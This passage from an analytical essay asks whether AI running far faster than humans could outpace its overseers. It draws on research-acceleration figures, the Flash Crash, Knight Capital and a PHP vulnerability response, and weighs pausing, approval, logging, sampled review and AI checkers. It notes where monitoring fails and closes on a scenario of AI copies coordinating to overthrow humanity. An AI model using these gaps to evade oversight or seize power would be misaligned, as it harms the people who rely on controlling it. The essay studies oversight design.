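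Gwern is mainly interested in the *emulated brain*, a simulation of a human brain on a computer, which is much better off than a person in a room in four ways. First, it can communicate. At 365 times human speed, a web page that loads in one second takes six minutes of its time, which is tedious but far better than waiting for the door, and it can work on something else in the meantime. Second, it draws on the outside world's power stations and chip factories, so it doesn't have to live on what it brought along. Third, it can get new resources and change in ways that a person in a room cannot. Fourth, it doesn't age, so it has plenty of time to earn twelve doctorates. Gwern suspects that people who dismiss the value of speed are imagining an AI stuck in the room.

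That is a fair criticism, but switching tasks raises an AI's total output without making any single plan finish sooner. An AI with a hundred projects can work on the others while one waits, so it gets far more done in a year. A plan with three consecutive waits of a month each still takes three months. Task switching therefore matters to someone worried about the total output of AI, but overseers trying to catch one dangerous plan still have the full three months.

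### Signals, sensors and arms

Even a mind with a good connection has to wait for signals to arrive. Sandberg calculates that computer components switch about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter allows, so chips could become much faster. Communication can get almost no faster, because signals already travel at close to the speed of light (about 70% of it in optical fibre). A message sent by fibre from London to New York and back takes at least 53 milliseconds, which is 5 seconds of subjective time at 90 times human speed, 9 minutes at 10,000 times and 15 hours at a million times.

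Faster sensing is also limited, because a sensor collects less signal in a shorter reading. Suppose a camera collects 10,000 photons from a dim spot in a hundredth of a second. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies by about 100, or 1%, and the picture is clear. An AI running 10,000 times faster might want frames 10,000 times shorter, but each would contain one photon on average, and more than a third would contain none. Adding the frames together would recover the picture, but collecting them would take as long as the slow camera's single frame. Brighter light would help where the AI controls the lighting.

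Moving things is slower still. If an arm or other *actuator* has length $L$, signals travel along it at speed $v$, and $K$ measures how sluggish it is for its size, then a processor running at frequency $f$ goes through

$$\left(\frac{2}{v} + K\right) L f$$

cycles before it gets a response. (Sandberg's paper divides by $f$, but a faster processor fits more cycles into the same delay.) Take a one-metre robot arm that needs half a second to move, and a 2-gigahertz chip. The signals account for about 20 cycles and the movement for a billion.

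By the same formula, smaller machines respond faster. A device a thousandth of a millimetre long that was just as sluggish for its size would respond in about 1,000 cycles. The tiny machines at the end of "That Alien Message" would therefore be quick as well as powerful.

Sandberg also describes cases in which a small gain in speed makes a large difference because it crosses a threshold. Amdahl's law leaves these out because it counts only total time. An airbag's controller has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Electronics became fast enough in the early 1970s, and further speed has mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them. For a system competing with its overseers, a threshold might be the time until the next inspection, and doubling its speed could matter a great deal or not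 at all, depending on whether that got it past the threshold.

### From proofs to productivity

Mathematics involves very little physical waiting, and it advanced very fast in 2026. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* describes an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in November. According to the proof, multiplying two large $n$-by-$n$ grids of numbers takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations and no fewer. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37.

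A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, appeared the same month. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, credits it to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. The first computer-checked version ran to 17.4 million lines in the proof language Lean, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Reading one line a second without a break would take about 200 days for the long version and 21 hours for the short one. A computer can check either version without a human reader, but people who want to understand the proof have to read it, so the length of the first version created a delay that Claude then reduced by shortening it.

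Cryptography is similar, since an attack is mathematics that a computer can test. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack in 60 hours that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. These times don't give a speed-up factor, because nobody knows how long the reviewers would have taken to find the attack. They weren't all working on it full-time, and none of them found it.

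Protein design still depends on laboratories. OpenAI tested proteins designed with its GPT-6 models in November 2026, and according to UA.News about 11% of the designs bound to their targets. Nobody could tell which ones without making and testing them. At that rate, a laboratory that tests 26 designs together has a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds, assuming the designs succeed or fail independently. At a success rate of 1%, it would need to test nearly 300 for the same chance. Better designs mean fewer tests and perhaps fewer rounds of testing, but each round takes as long as before. Binding is also only an early step toward a useful drug, and later steps include tests in animals and patients.

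Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes this as an example of thinking inside the AI companies, but predicts that the pace of experiments will be the main limit in most laboratory science. By Amdahl's law, Amodei's tenfold speed-up is possible only if at least 90% of the time biology now takes is spent on work that AI can speed up, even if AI does that work instantly. That may be true, but it depends more on how biologists' time is divided than on how clever the AI is.

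The effect on whole economies has been small so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range for the previous two years. One reason, according to *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), is that information technology makes up about 1% of the economy and well-defined coding tasks are only a small part of that. If 1% of an economy's work became instant and nothing else changed, the economy would get about 1% faster.

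New technologies also spread slowly. Inference Magazine notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam in the American economy until 1920. Writing before the advances of 2026, it expected AI to add between 3 and 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably toward the lower end. Productivity figures don't yet show an increase close to that size. But they are weak evidence about the argument from speed, because an AI working on its own plan wouldn't have to wait for thousands of companies to reorganise.

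### AI research needs chips

AI research falls between mathematics and biology. Nobody has to wait for cells to grow, but every experiment needs chips, and a large training run takes months however well people plan it. Inference Magazine argues that leading AI companies are short of computing power for experiments rather than short of researchers. It quotes a researcher working on Google's Gemini who guessed that the project would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power.

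Digital researchers can speed up a company's work even if their ideas are no better than those of the best humans, because researchers also spend their days writing code and working out why it failed. Inference Magazine goes too far when it concludes that a company should run no such digital researchers because they use chips that could run experiments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from inside its research organisation. Until June 2026, coding agents (models that do programming work on their own) ran for less time in total than the human staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though researchers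 had many more chips as well.

In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone still had to help the agent at least once. Waiting for help can cancel most of the gain from speed. An agent working at 27 times human speed, the favourable figure for the fastest service on software tasks, would finish a six-hour job in 13 minutes. If it got stuck once and waited two hours for someone to notice, it would finish only 2.7 times as fast as a person.

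Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI does not expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these measures suggest. As agents take over the easier tasks, researchers spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and computing power may also become a tighter limit.

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

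Individual researchers report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain doesn't mean the company gains as much.

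Amdahl's law shows how both numbers could be right. If 55% of the work of improving models became 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Speeding up that 55% further would add little, since even if it took no time, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast. But METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident of this. So either AI is starting to speed up the other 45% as well, or the employees' estimate is too high.

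The estimate is probably too high. When a previous model, Claude Mythos, supposedly made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that it really made them work about 1.55 times as fast. Readers of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR discussed a related problem with counting code. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and need both in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the amount of code they can use. Much of any further increase would be code they previously wouldn't have bothered to write.

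Chips may also deserve more of the credit. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy more chips for their *experiments*, because ideas are worth little until someone tests them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress is proportional to

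$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power for research. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. Once Tadepalli counts the added chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

### Using thought to shorten the wait

Amdahl's law assumes that people go through the same slow steps as before. Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply was that a fast thinker would look for ways around those steps. An old puzzle shows how well this can work. One of 1,000 bottles contains a poison, and a chemical test that takes a day can detect even a drop of it. Testing one bottle a day could take almost three years. A cleverer chemist numbers the bottles in binary, with ten digits each. For each digit, the chemist mixes a drop from every bottle that has a 1 in that position, then tests all ten mixtures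 at once. A day later, the chemist can read off the poisoned bottle's number by writing a 1 for each positive result and a 0 for each negative one.

The chemist has cut years of waiting to one day, using only thought and ten test kits. That day remains because planning can't make the test itself run faster. The method also requires knowing the possible answers in advance. When each result leads to a question that nobody could have asked before seeing it, the tests have to be run one after another.

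Simulation can sometimes remove even the last day by replacing a test with a calculation. It works best where people have already measured how things behave, as with ordinary car crashes, and helps least when they are still trying to discover that behaviour. Some simulations, like that of the three planets, are also slow because their steps must run in order. Sandberg is still fairly optimistic about shortcuts. Circuit designers routinely solve problems of a kind that should be hopeless in the worst case, because the examples they meet in practice have features that a good program can exploit.

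If better thinking also makes the slow part $k$ times shorter, Amdahl's law becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p)/k + p/s}$$

and the ceiling rises in proportion to $k$. The whole disagreement about thought and experiment can then be stated as a disagreement about how large $k$ can get.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures something very like $k$ for AI research. It tests how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model describes an experiment to a separate coding agent, which writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, with no other limit on how much the model can think.

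Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The experiments ran one at a time, so a factor of 2.3 means reaching the same score in less than half the chip time on the same hardware. In the project with 90 days of thinking and 10 of waiting, thinking 100 times as fast with a $k$ of 2.3 would make the whole project about 19 times as fast, compared with about 9 times from faster thinking alone.

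The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model might be only slightly better than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and scores that are easy to check. They measured only how well the models design and interpret experiments, not how well they choose a worthwhile problem. That choice is harder to test because experts disagree about which problems are worthwhile. When Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, it estimated that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

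On TasteVal, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, ignoring how much chip time they used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Models are quickly getting better at reaching an expert's result with fewer experiments, but they are improving more slowly at going beyond it.

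### How far can this go?

If AI makes AI research faster, the next model should make it faster still. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into an existing forecasting model, in what they call a naive substitution, and its probability of a runaway improvement driven by research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. Forecasters had been underestimating the pace, at least recently. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

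Ege Erdil, whose work on inference speed explained why adding GPUs stops helping, is one of the better-informed doubters. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagreed mainly about a *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from the outside world, and each improvement speeds up the next. The gains continue for many orders of magnitude, so that perhaps ten years of progress take six months.

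Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate their research in 2027. They agreed that the gap between them was not very large and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil's view has also changed. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected transformative AI in 2045 or later as of April 2025, and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

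Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speed-up, and whether it is possible with a fixed stock of chips depends on how well thought can substitute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, more labour can always make up for a lack of chips. A twentyfold speed-up would take about 230 times as much research labour, which companies that can run millions of AI copies could plausibly supply. Under Amdahl's law, if experiments take up at least a tenth of the work and cannot be shortened, no amount of labour can speed up research more than tenfold. The two formulas can give almost the same answer for a twofold speed-up, so what has happened at Anthropic so far is weak evidence about which will hold for a twentyfold one.

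Patel, who sides with the faster forecasts, argues that AI research resembles mathematics because researchers can check their progress easily. One standard measure is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Cindy Wu, a critic whose objection Patel discusses, replies that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat, and that mistakes are hard to fix later. Patel answers with a study of language models from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. The data improved mostly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate more of it by computer, neither of which requires a laboratory.

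If that pattern continues, AI research may need less from the physical world than most sciences do. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports the AI safety researcher's view that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. Slow tests in biology and manufacturing would then delay such a system's use of its abilities, but not its arrival.

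## Can slower overseers keep control of a faster system?

Slow experiments and scarce chips give overseers extra time, but overseers still have to notice a problem and respond before that time runs out. The premise about slow overseers is that they can't. Experience in finance and computer security provides some test of this premise, because people in those fields have worked for years with machines that outpace them and have sometimes lost control.

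### The cybernetic gap

Sandberg uses the term *cybernetic gap* for the difference between how fast a process changes and how fast its controller can respond. The gap matters in steering a boat, for example, because a helmsman who reacts late keeps turning after the boat is back on course, overshoots, and then makes the same mistake in the other direction.

Suppose the helmsman turns the boat back at a rate proportional to the error. If the boat is $x$ degrees off course and each correction comes $\tau$ seconds late, then

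$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

where $k$ is how strongly the helmsman corrects. If $k$ is 0.1, a boat 10 degrees off course turns back at one degree a second. With a delay of 3 seconds, it returns smoothly. With 10 seconds, it swings from side to side, but the swings die away. With 20 seconds, each swing is larger than the last, and the helmsman would do better to let go of the wheel. The swings grow whenever $k\tau$ is more than $\pi/2$, or about 1.57.

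Whether a controller can steady a process depends only on the product of the process's speed and the controller's reaction time, so a boat that responds ten times as quickly is as easy to steer only if its helmsman also reacts ten times as quickly. Sandberg uses the term *cybernetic feedback shift* for the change that occurs when control becomes fast enough to steady a process. The reverse can also happen. A system that has been stable for years may become unmanageable because the process has sped up and its controller has not.

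Some processes, such as a panic or a computer virus, grow by themselves. A controller that simply reacts to its latest reading can bring such a process under control only if its delay is less than about 1.4 doubling times, or 87 seconds for a process that doubles every minute. Someone with an off switch doesn't have to meet this limit, but does have to use the switch before the damage is too great, and the same process grows about a thousandfold in ten minutes.

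Sandberg describes three ways of losing control. In a *direct* loss, overseers cannot understand what is happening or decide what to do fast enough. In an *emergent* loss, each part of a system works well but the whole misbehaves. In *asynchrony*, parts that need to act together cannot coordinate in time. Empires also had to deal with slow communication. The capital would lose a rebellious province that could raise an army before troops arrived, so rulers gave local governors the power to respond at once.

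### The Flash Crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

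This created a feedback loop, because heavier trading made the program sell faster. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in thousandths of a second, first bought some of the contracts and then sold to reduce their holdings, which added to the volume. Over the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 and bought only about 50,000.

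By 2:45:28 the futures had fallen 5.1%, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Traders could still enter or cancel orders during the pause, and trading resumed with an auction. The price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The fund's program and the fast traders' programs all did what their owners had built them to do, so the loss of control emerged from how the programs interacted.

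Individual shares fared worse because trading venues did not slow down together. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, but CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, reports that orders went to other venues, where prices kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the pause in futures. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, counted more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% different from those moments before, some at a penny or less and others as high as $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

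The CFTC, which regulates futures, records in its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* that regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and a full report after 147 days. Explaining the crash therefore took almost 6,000 times as long as the crash did. But the five-second pause did not require anyone to understand the cause or make a decision at 2:45, because the exchange had prepared it in advance.

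### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm, used a program called a router to send share orders to the market. The SEC (2013) found that a 2005 change to the router's code had broken a function that Knight no longer meant to use but had never removed. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, some customer orders triggered the old function, which could not detect when an order was complete.

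In 45 minutes the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight traded 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

This was a direct loss of control, even though people had time to act. Forty-five minutes is long enough to unplug a machine. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that orders continued while technology staff looked for the cause. The SEC also found that Knight lacked adequate written procedures for responding to such incidents. A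 simple rule to stop trading first and investigate afterwards could have saved most of the money.

### What circuit breakers miss

After the Flash Crash, *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to restore order. In June 2010, the SEC approved five-minute pauses in trading a large company's shares if their price moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators later replaced these pauses with moving price limits for each share and tightened the rules for the whole market. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes.

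Such *circuit breakers* can work without any understanding of a crisis, but they need a measure that reliably shows one. Sandberg points out that a poor measure gives false alarms, misses real trouble, or both. Price and volume are sensible measures, but they may not reveal a change in how different prices move together, which can also warn of a crisis. Breakers can also create a false sense of security, because they stop the events their designers described but may let anything else through.

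Knight's losses came after the new pauses took effect. The pauses responded to sudden price moves, but Knight's main problem was that it was buying billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares. The SEC found that Knight had no automatic link between the account receiving those shares and the limits on the firm's total exposure.

A circuit breaker also has to cover everyone who can continue the activity elsewhere. The futures pause worked because it applied to the whole market for that contract. When one stock exchange slowed trading on its own, some of the selling moved to other venues.

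### The race to patch PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let attackers run their own code on a web server without logging in. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at the security firm Wiz, who said that proving the flaws exploitable had been at the limit of human researchers' ability, and that leading AI models had made this substantially easier. Defenders therefore had to expect attackers to use similar models.

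The developers planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but news of the flaws leaked two days early and they brought the release forward by a day. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives the timeline. On the evening of 20 October, Calif, a security company that had reported one of the flaws, accidentally published a video of its attack working. Scanning tools named after the flaws appeared about eight hours later, ten hours before the fixes. Not all of them belonged to attackers, since the senders of about a third of the traffic labelled it as defensive. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, before the flaws became public.

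Some defences were very fast. By the day of the release, the internet company Cloudflare was filtering known forms of the attack for all its customers, including non-paying ones. Installing the fixes took much longer. *PHP exploitation in full force* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that administrators updated about 4.3 million PHP services on each of the first two days after the release, and that the pace then fell sharply. Nearly a week after the release, 11.2 million of the services that revealed their version had a fixed one and 32.5 million did not. At the early pace, updating the rest would have taken about eight more days. *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched on 19 November. These counts are rough because servers often report their versions incorrectly.

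The disaster many people expected had not happened by late October. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public reports of successful attacks on real organisations as of 26 October, although attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. The security firm Dream then reported the first confirmed break-ins. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), the attackers breached 25 servers and went from first connection to lasting control in less than 15 minutes. About three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins from millions of attempts.

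Slow defenders mostly escaped because the attack was hard to repeat. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* explains that servers differ so much that attackers had to adapt it to each target. In Hacktron's tests, leading AI models adapted the attack in hours, while the open models it tried could not. Hacktron expects that gap to shrink, so defenders may not have the same protection next time. It is also unclear how much the attackers relied on AI. Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools on their machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack.

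### What overseers can do without being fast

The overseers of a faster AI are in a better position than the people defending PHP servers, who had no way to stop the attackers' computers. The AI runs on hardware that the overseers, or a company renting it to them, can switch off.

**Pausing** a system stops its thinking but not its overseers'. If a system thinks $s$ times as fast as a person and runs for a share $f$ of the time, its average speed is $sf$ times a person's. Overseers of a system running at 90 times human speed could let it work for one hour in every 90 and spend the rest studying what it had done, and it would get no more thinking done than a person. To stay within the same limit, a system running at 10,000 times human speed could run for less than nine seconds a day, and the captives in "That Alien Message" for about 1.4 microseconds.

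Pausing works only if the overseers can stop every copy and use the time they gain. They also give up the work the system would have done, which in the first example is 89 hours in every 90. Few operators would accept that permanently, so pauses make most sense before important steps or when something looks wrong. Pauses can also interrupt services that people need. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't fix them immediately. London's Metropolitan Police took its website down, and so did Australia's signals intelligence agency, whose site carried its own advice about the flaws.

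**Requiring approval** lets the system think at full speed but makes it wait for a person's approval before it acts, for example by spending money or changing important software. This works if every consequential act goes through the approval step and the reviewer can recognise a bad one. It also causes delays and takes staff time. A reviewer who receives 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Giving each one five minutes would take ten or eleven reviewers.

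Requiring human approval doesn't help when events move too fast for people to review them. Sandberg gives the example of nuclear missiles, which would take about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough time for an emergency call. Between Islamabad and Delhi, they would take five minutes. Sandberg also describes drone pilots as the slowest part of their system, blamed both for poor performance and for morally questionable actions. A reviewer in that position will probably feel pressure to approve things quickly.

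Requiring approval works much better when overseers are willing to pause the system after catching a harmful request. Suppose reviewers catch 99% of harmful requests and a system makes 100 of them. If the reviewers only reject the ones they catch, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through, assuming that their mistakes are independent. If they stop the system after the first catch, the chance is 1%, because a harmful request gets through only if they miss the first one. But reviewers also reject harmless requests by mistake, and stopping for each of those could interrupt a lot of useful work.

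**Keeping records** lets people study at their own pace what a system did in minutes. The records must be complete and must still exist when someone needs them. Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) advised organisations to consider preserving server logs from 1 August onward, since attempted attacks had begun before the flaws became public. That advice was dated 26 October, by which time an organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost nearly two months of them. Keeping records requires storage, creates privacy risks and takes a great deal of investigators' time. Records prevent harm only if somebody reads them before the next incident.

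**Restoring an earlier version** can undo damage inside a system that the overseers control. After the Flash Crash, the Nasdaq exchange announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the market price, so someone who had sold at a 50% loss would not have qualified. To restore a system, overseers need an earlier version they can trust, and they lose any good work done since. They also can't take back what has already left the system. Lowenstein Sandler notes that fixing a server doesn't protect passwords that attackers may already have copied.

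Fast automated checkers narrow the cybernetic gap by speeding up the controller. According to the SEC, Knight had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving its router with those entered. Because the router was sending out thousands of orders for every one that came in, a very simple checker could have stopped it within seconds.

A checker's designers have to know what it should look for. Cloudflare's filters covered known forms of the PHP attack, but Fastly warned that the attack contained no fixed text for a filter to match. Checkers also use computing power and raise false alarms. If a checker wrongly blocks one action in 1,000, a system that takes 100,000 actions a day will stop needlessly 100 times a day.

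### Seeing a reason to act

Someone has to see a reason to use these powers, and the PHP flaws show how long that can take. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a developer working for the PHP Group noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody had yet found a way to exploit it, so the group dealt with other problems first. Each proposed fix had drawbacks, and the group could not agree on one. The group made the flaw its top priority only on 11 August 2026, when Calif showed that an attacker could use it to take control of a server. It later called the delay an organisational failure.

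Faster machines made those two lost years more dangerous, though they did not cause them. A flaw that had seemed too hard to exploit became exploitable while people were still discussing it. An AI system could pose a similar problem if its overseers judged a warning sign by what the system could do a year earlier.

Overseers can partly make up for being slower by pausing the system whether or not they suspect a problem, such as for an inspection after a set number of hours of work. But this only helps if the inspection can find the problem. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor.

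### The price of delay

Competition makes all these measures harder to keep up. Sandberg cites estimates that a one-millisecond lead over rivals in financial trading is worth between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He also describes a model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, in which safety work slows a team down. In the model, teams tend to cut back on safety, and they take more risk if they can see their rivals' progress.

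When the Chicago exchange paused the futures market, it stopped every trader at once, so nobody lost ground by waiting. An AI company that pauses alone could fall behind its competitors. Governments could impose the same delay on all companies, and Sandberg cites compulsory delays on stock markets as an example of a speed limit regulators could set. Such delays would have to cover enough companies and countries, or work might move to places where it could go faster, as the share orders did in 2010.

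### More work than people can read

Even a patient overseer may not be able to read everything a model writes. A single instance writing continuously at the standard speed of 54 tokens a second produces about 3.5 million words a day. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need about 30 eight-hour days to read them.

Code takes longer to review than ordinary text. Suppose one token in ten that a model writes ends up in a finished program, a line of code takes ten tokens, and a careful reviewer gets through 400 lines an hour. One instance of the model running at standard speed would then need about five reviewers, and one running at 750 tokens a second would need nearly 70. These estimates are rough and assume that the model writes without stopping, which no agent does. But OpenAI's coding agents already run for about three times as many hours as its researchers work, so reviewing all their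 code closely could take up much of the time the agents save.

PHP's maintainers faced this kind of imbalance in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. According to @IT, AI tools helped find and reproduce flaws, but people still judged the reports and decided on fixes. The team published 15 flaws between July and late October and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Another 18 fixes followed in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a security firm used AI models to find one of the critical flaws.

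The same thing is happening across the software industry. Blaze Media's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026) quotes the researcher Jerry Gamblin, who calculated that the first 100,000 entries in the main public list of software flaws took 18 and a half years to appear. In 2026, another 100,000 appeared in 322 days, about 21 times as fast. Finding more flaws improves security in the long run, but somebody has to fix each one.

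Reviewers can check a sample instead of everything. If they closely examine a random 1% of code changes, and 300 of all the changes contain a deliberate fault, they have a 95% chance of examining at least one faulty change. If only one change is faulty, the chance is 1%. Because sampling can reveal repeated misbehavior but will usually miss a rare, serious act, overseers would do better to review every change to the most sensitive parts of a system and sample the rest.

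### Trusting the checkers and the advice

The obvious way to handle the volume is to let AI systems do most of the checking, but those systems need checking too. A program that compares two lists of orders is easy to trust, because a competent programmer can read all of it. Judging whether a long research plan is safe takes something nearly as capable as the system that wrote it, which probably means another language model. Overseers then need good reasons to trust that model, because a model capable enough to catch dangerous plans may also be capable enough to make them.

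Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two checkers that each miss one harmful act in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes are unrelated. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss the same acts, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Checkers from different developers should have fewer mistakes in common, although models trained on much the same text may still miss some of the same acts.

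Approval is hardest when reviewers understand exactly what the system is asking them to do but cannot tell what would follow from it. Vinge's captive is an example, since its captors set it free by taking its advice. More time helps reviewers if they know how to test the advice, or if they can try it on a small scale and reverse it. A computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians wouldn't have to trust the system that helped write it. Nobody can check a business strategy or a plan for safer AI that way, and overseers who follow one they cannot evaluate are relying on the system's honesty as well as its ability.

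## Would speed and numbers be enough to take power?

The last premise is that more time and more minds are enough for dominance. The two best-known recent arguments for this premise rely surprisingly little on speed, and both start from a very large number of capable workers.

Holden Karnofsky uses his estimate of several hundred million copies to argue that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat all of humanity combined. In Cold Takes, he accepts that a vastly superhuman AI might find a way to win, but he thinks the danger exists even without such an AI. The copies in his estimate would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1. As they earned money and multiplied, their "virtual economy" could become at least as big as the human one. Karnofsky says we would worry if that many skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the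 internet, so we should also worry about AIs without bodies.

He openly asks readers to assume that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that cooperate with each other to overthrow humanity, and he leaves explaining why to later essays.

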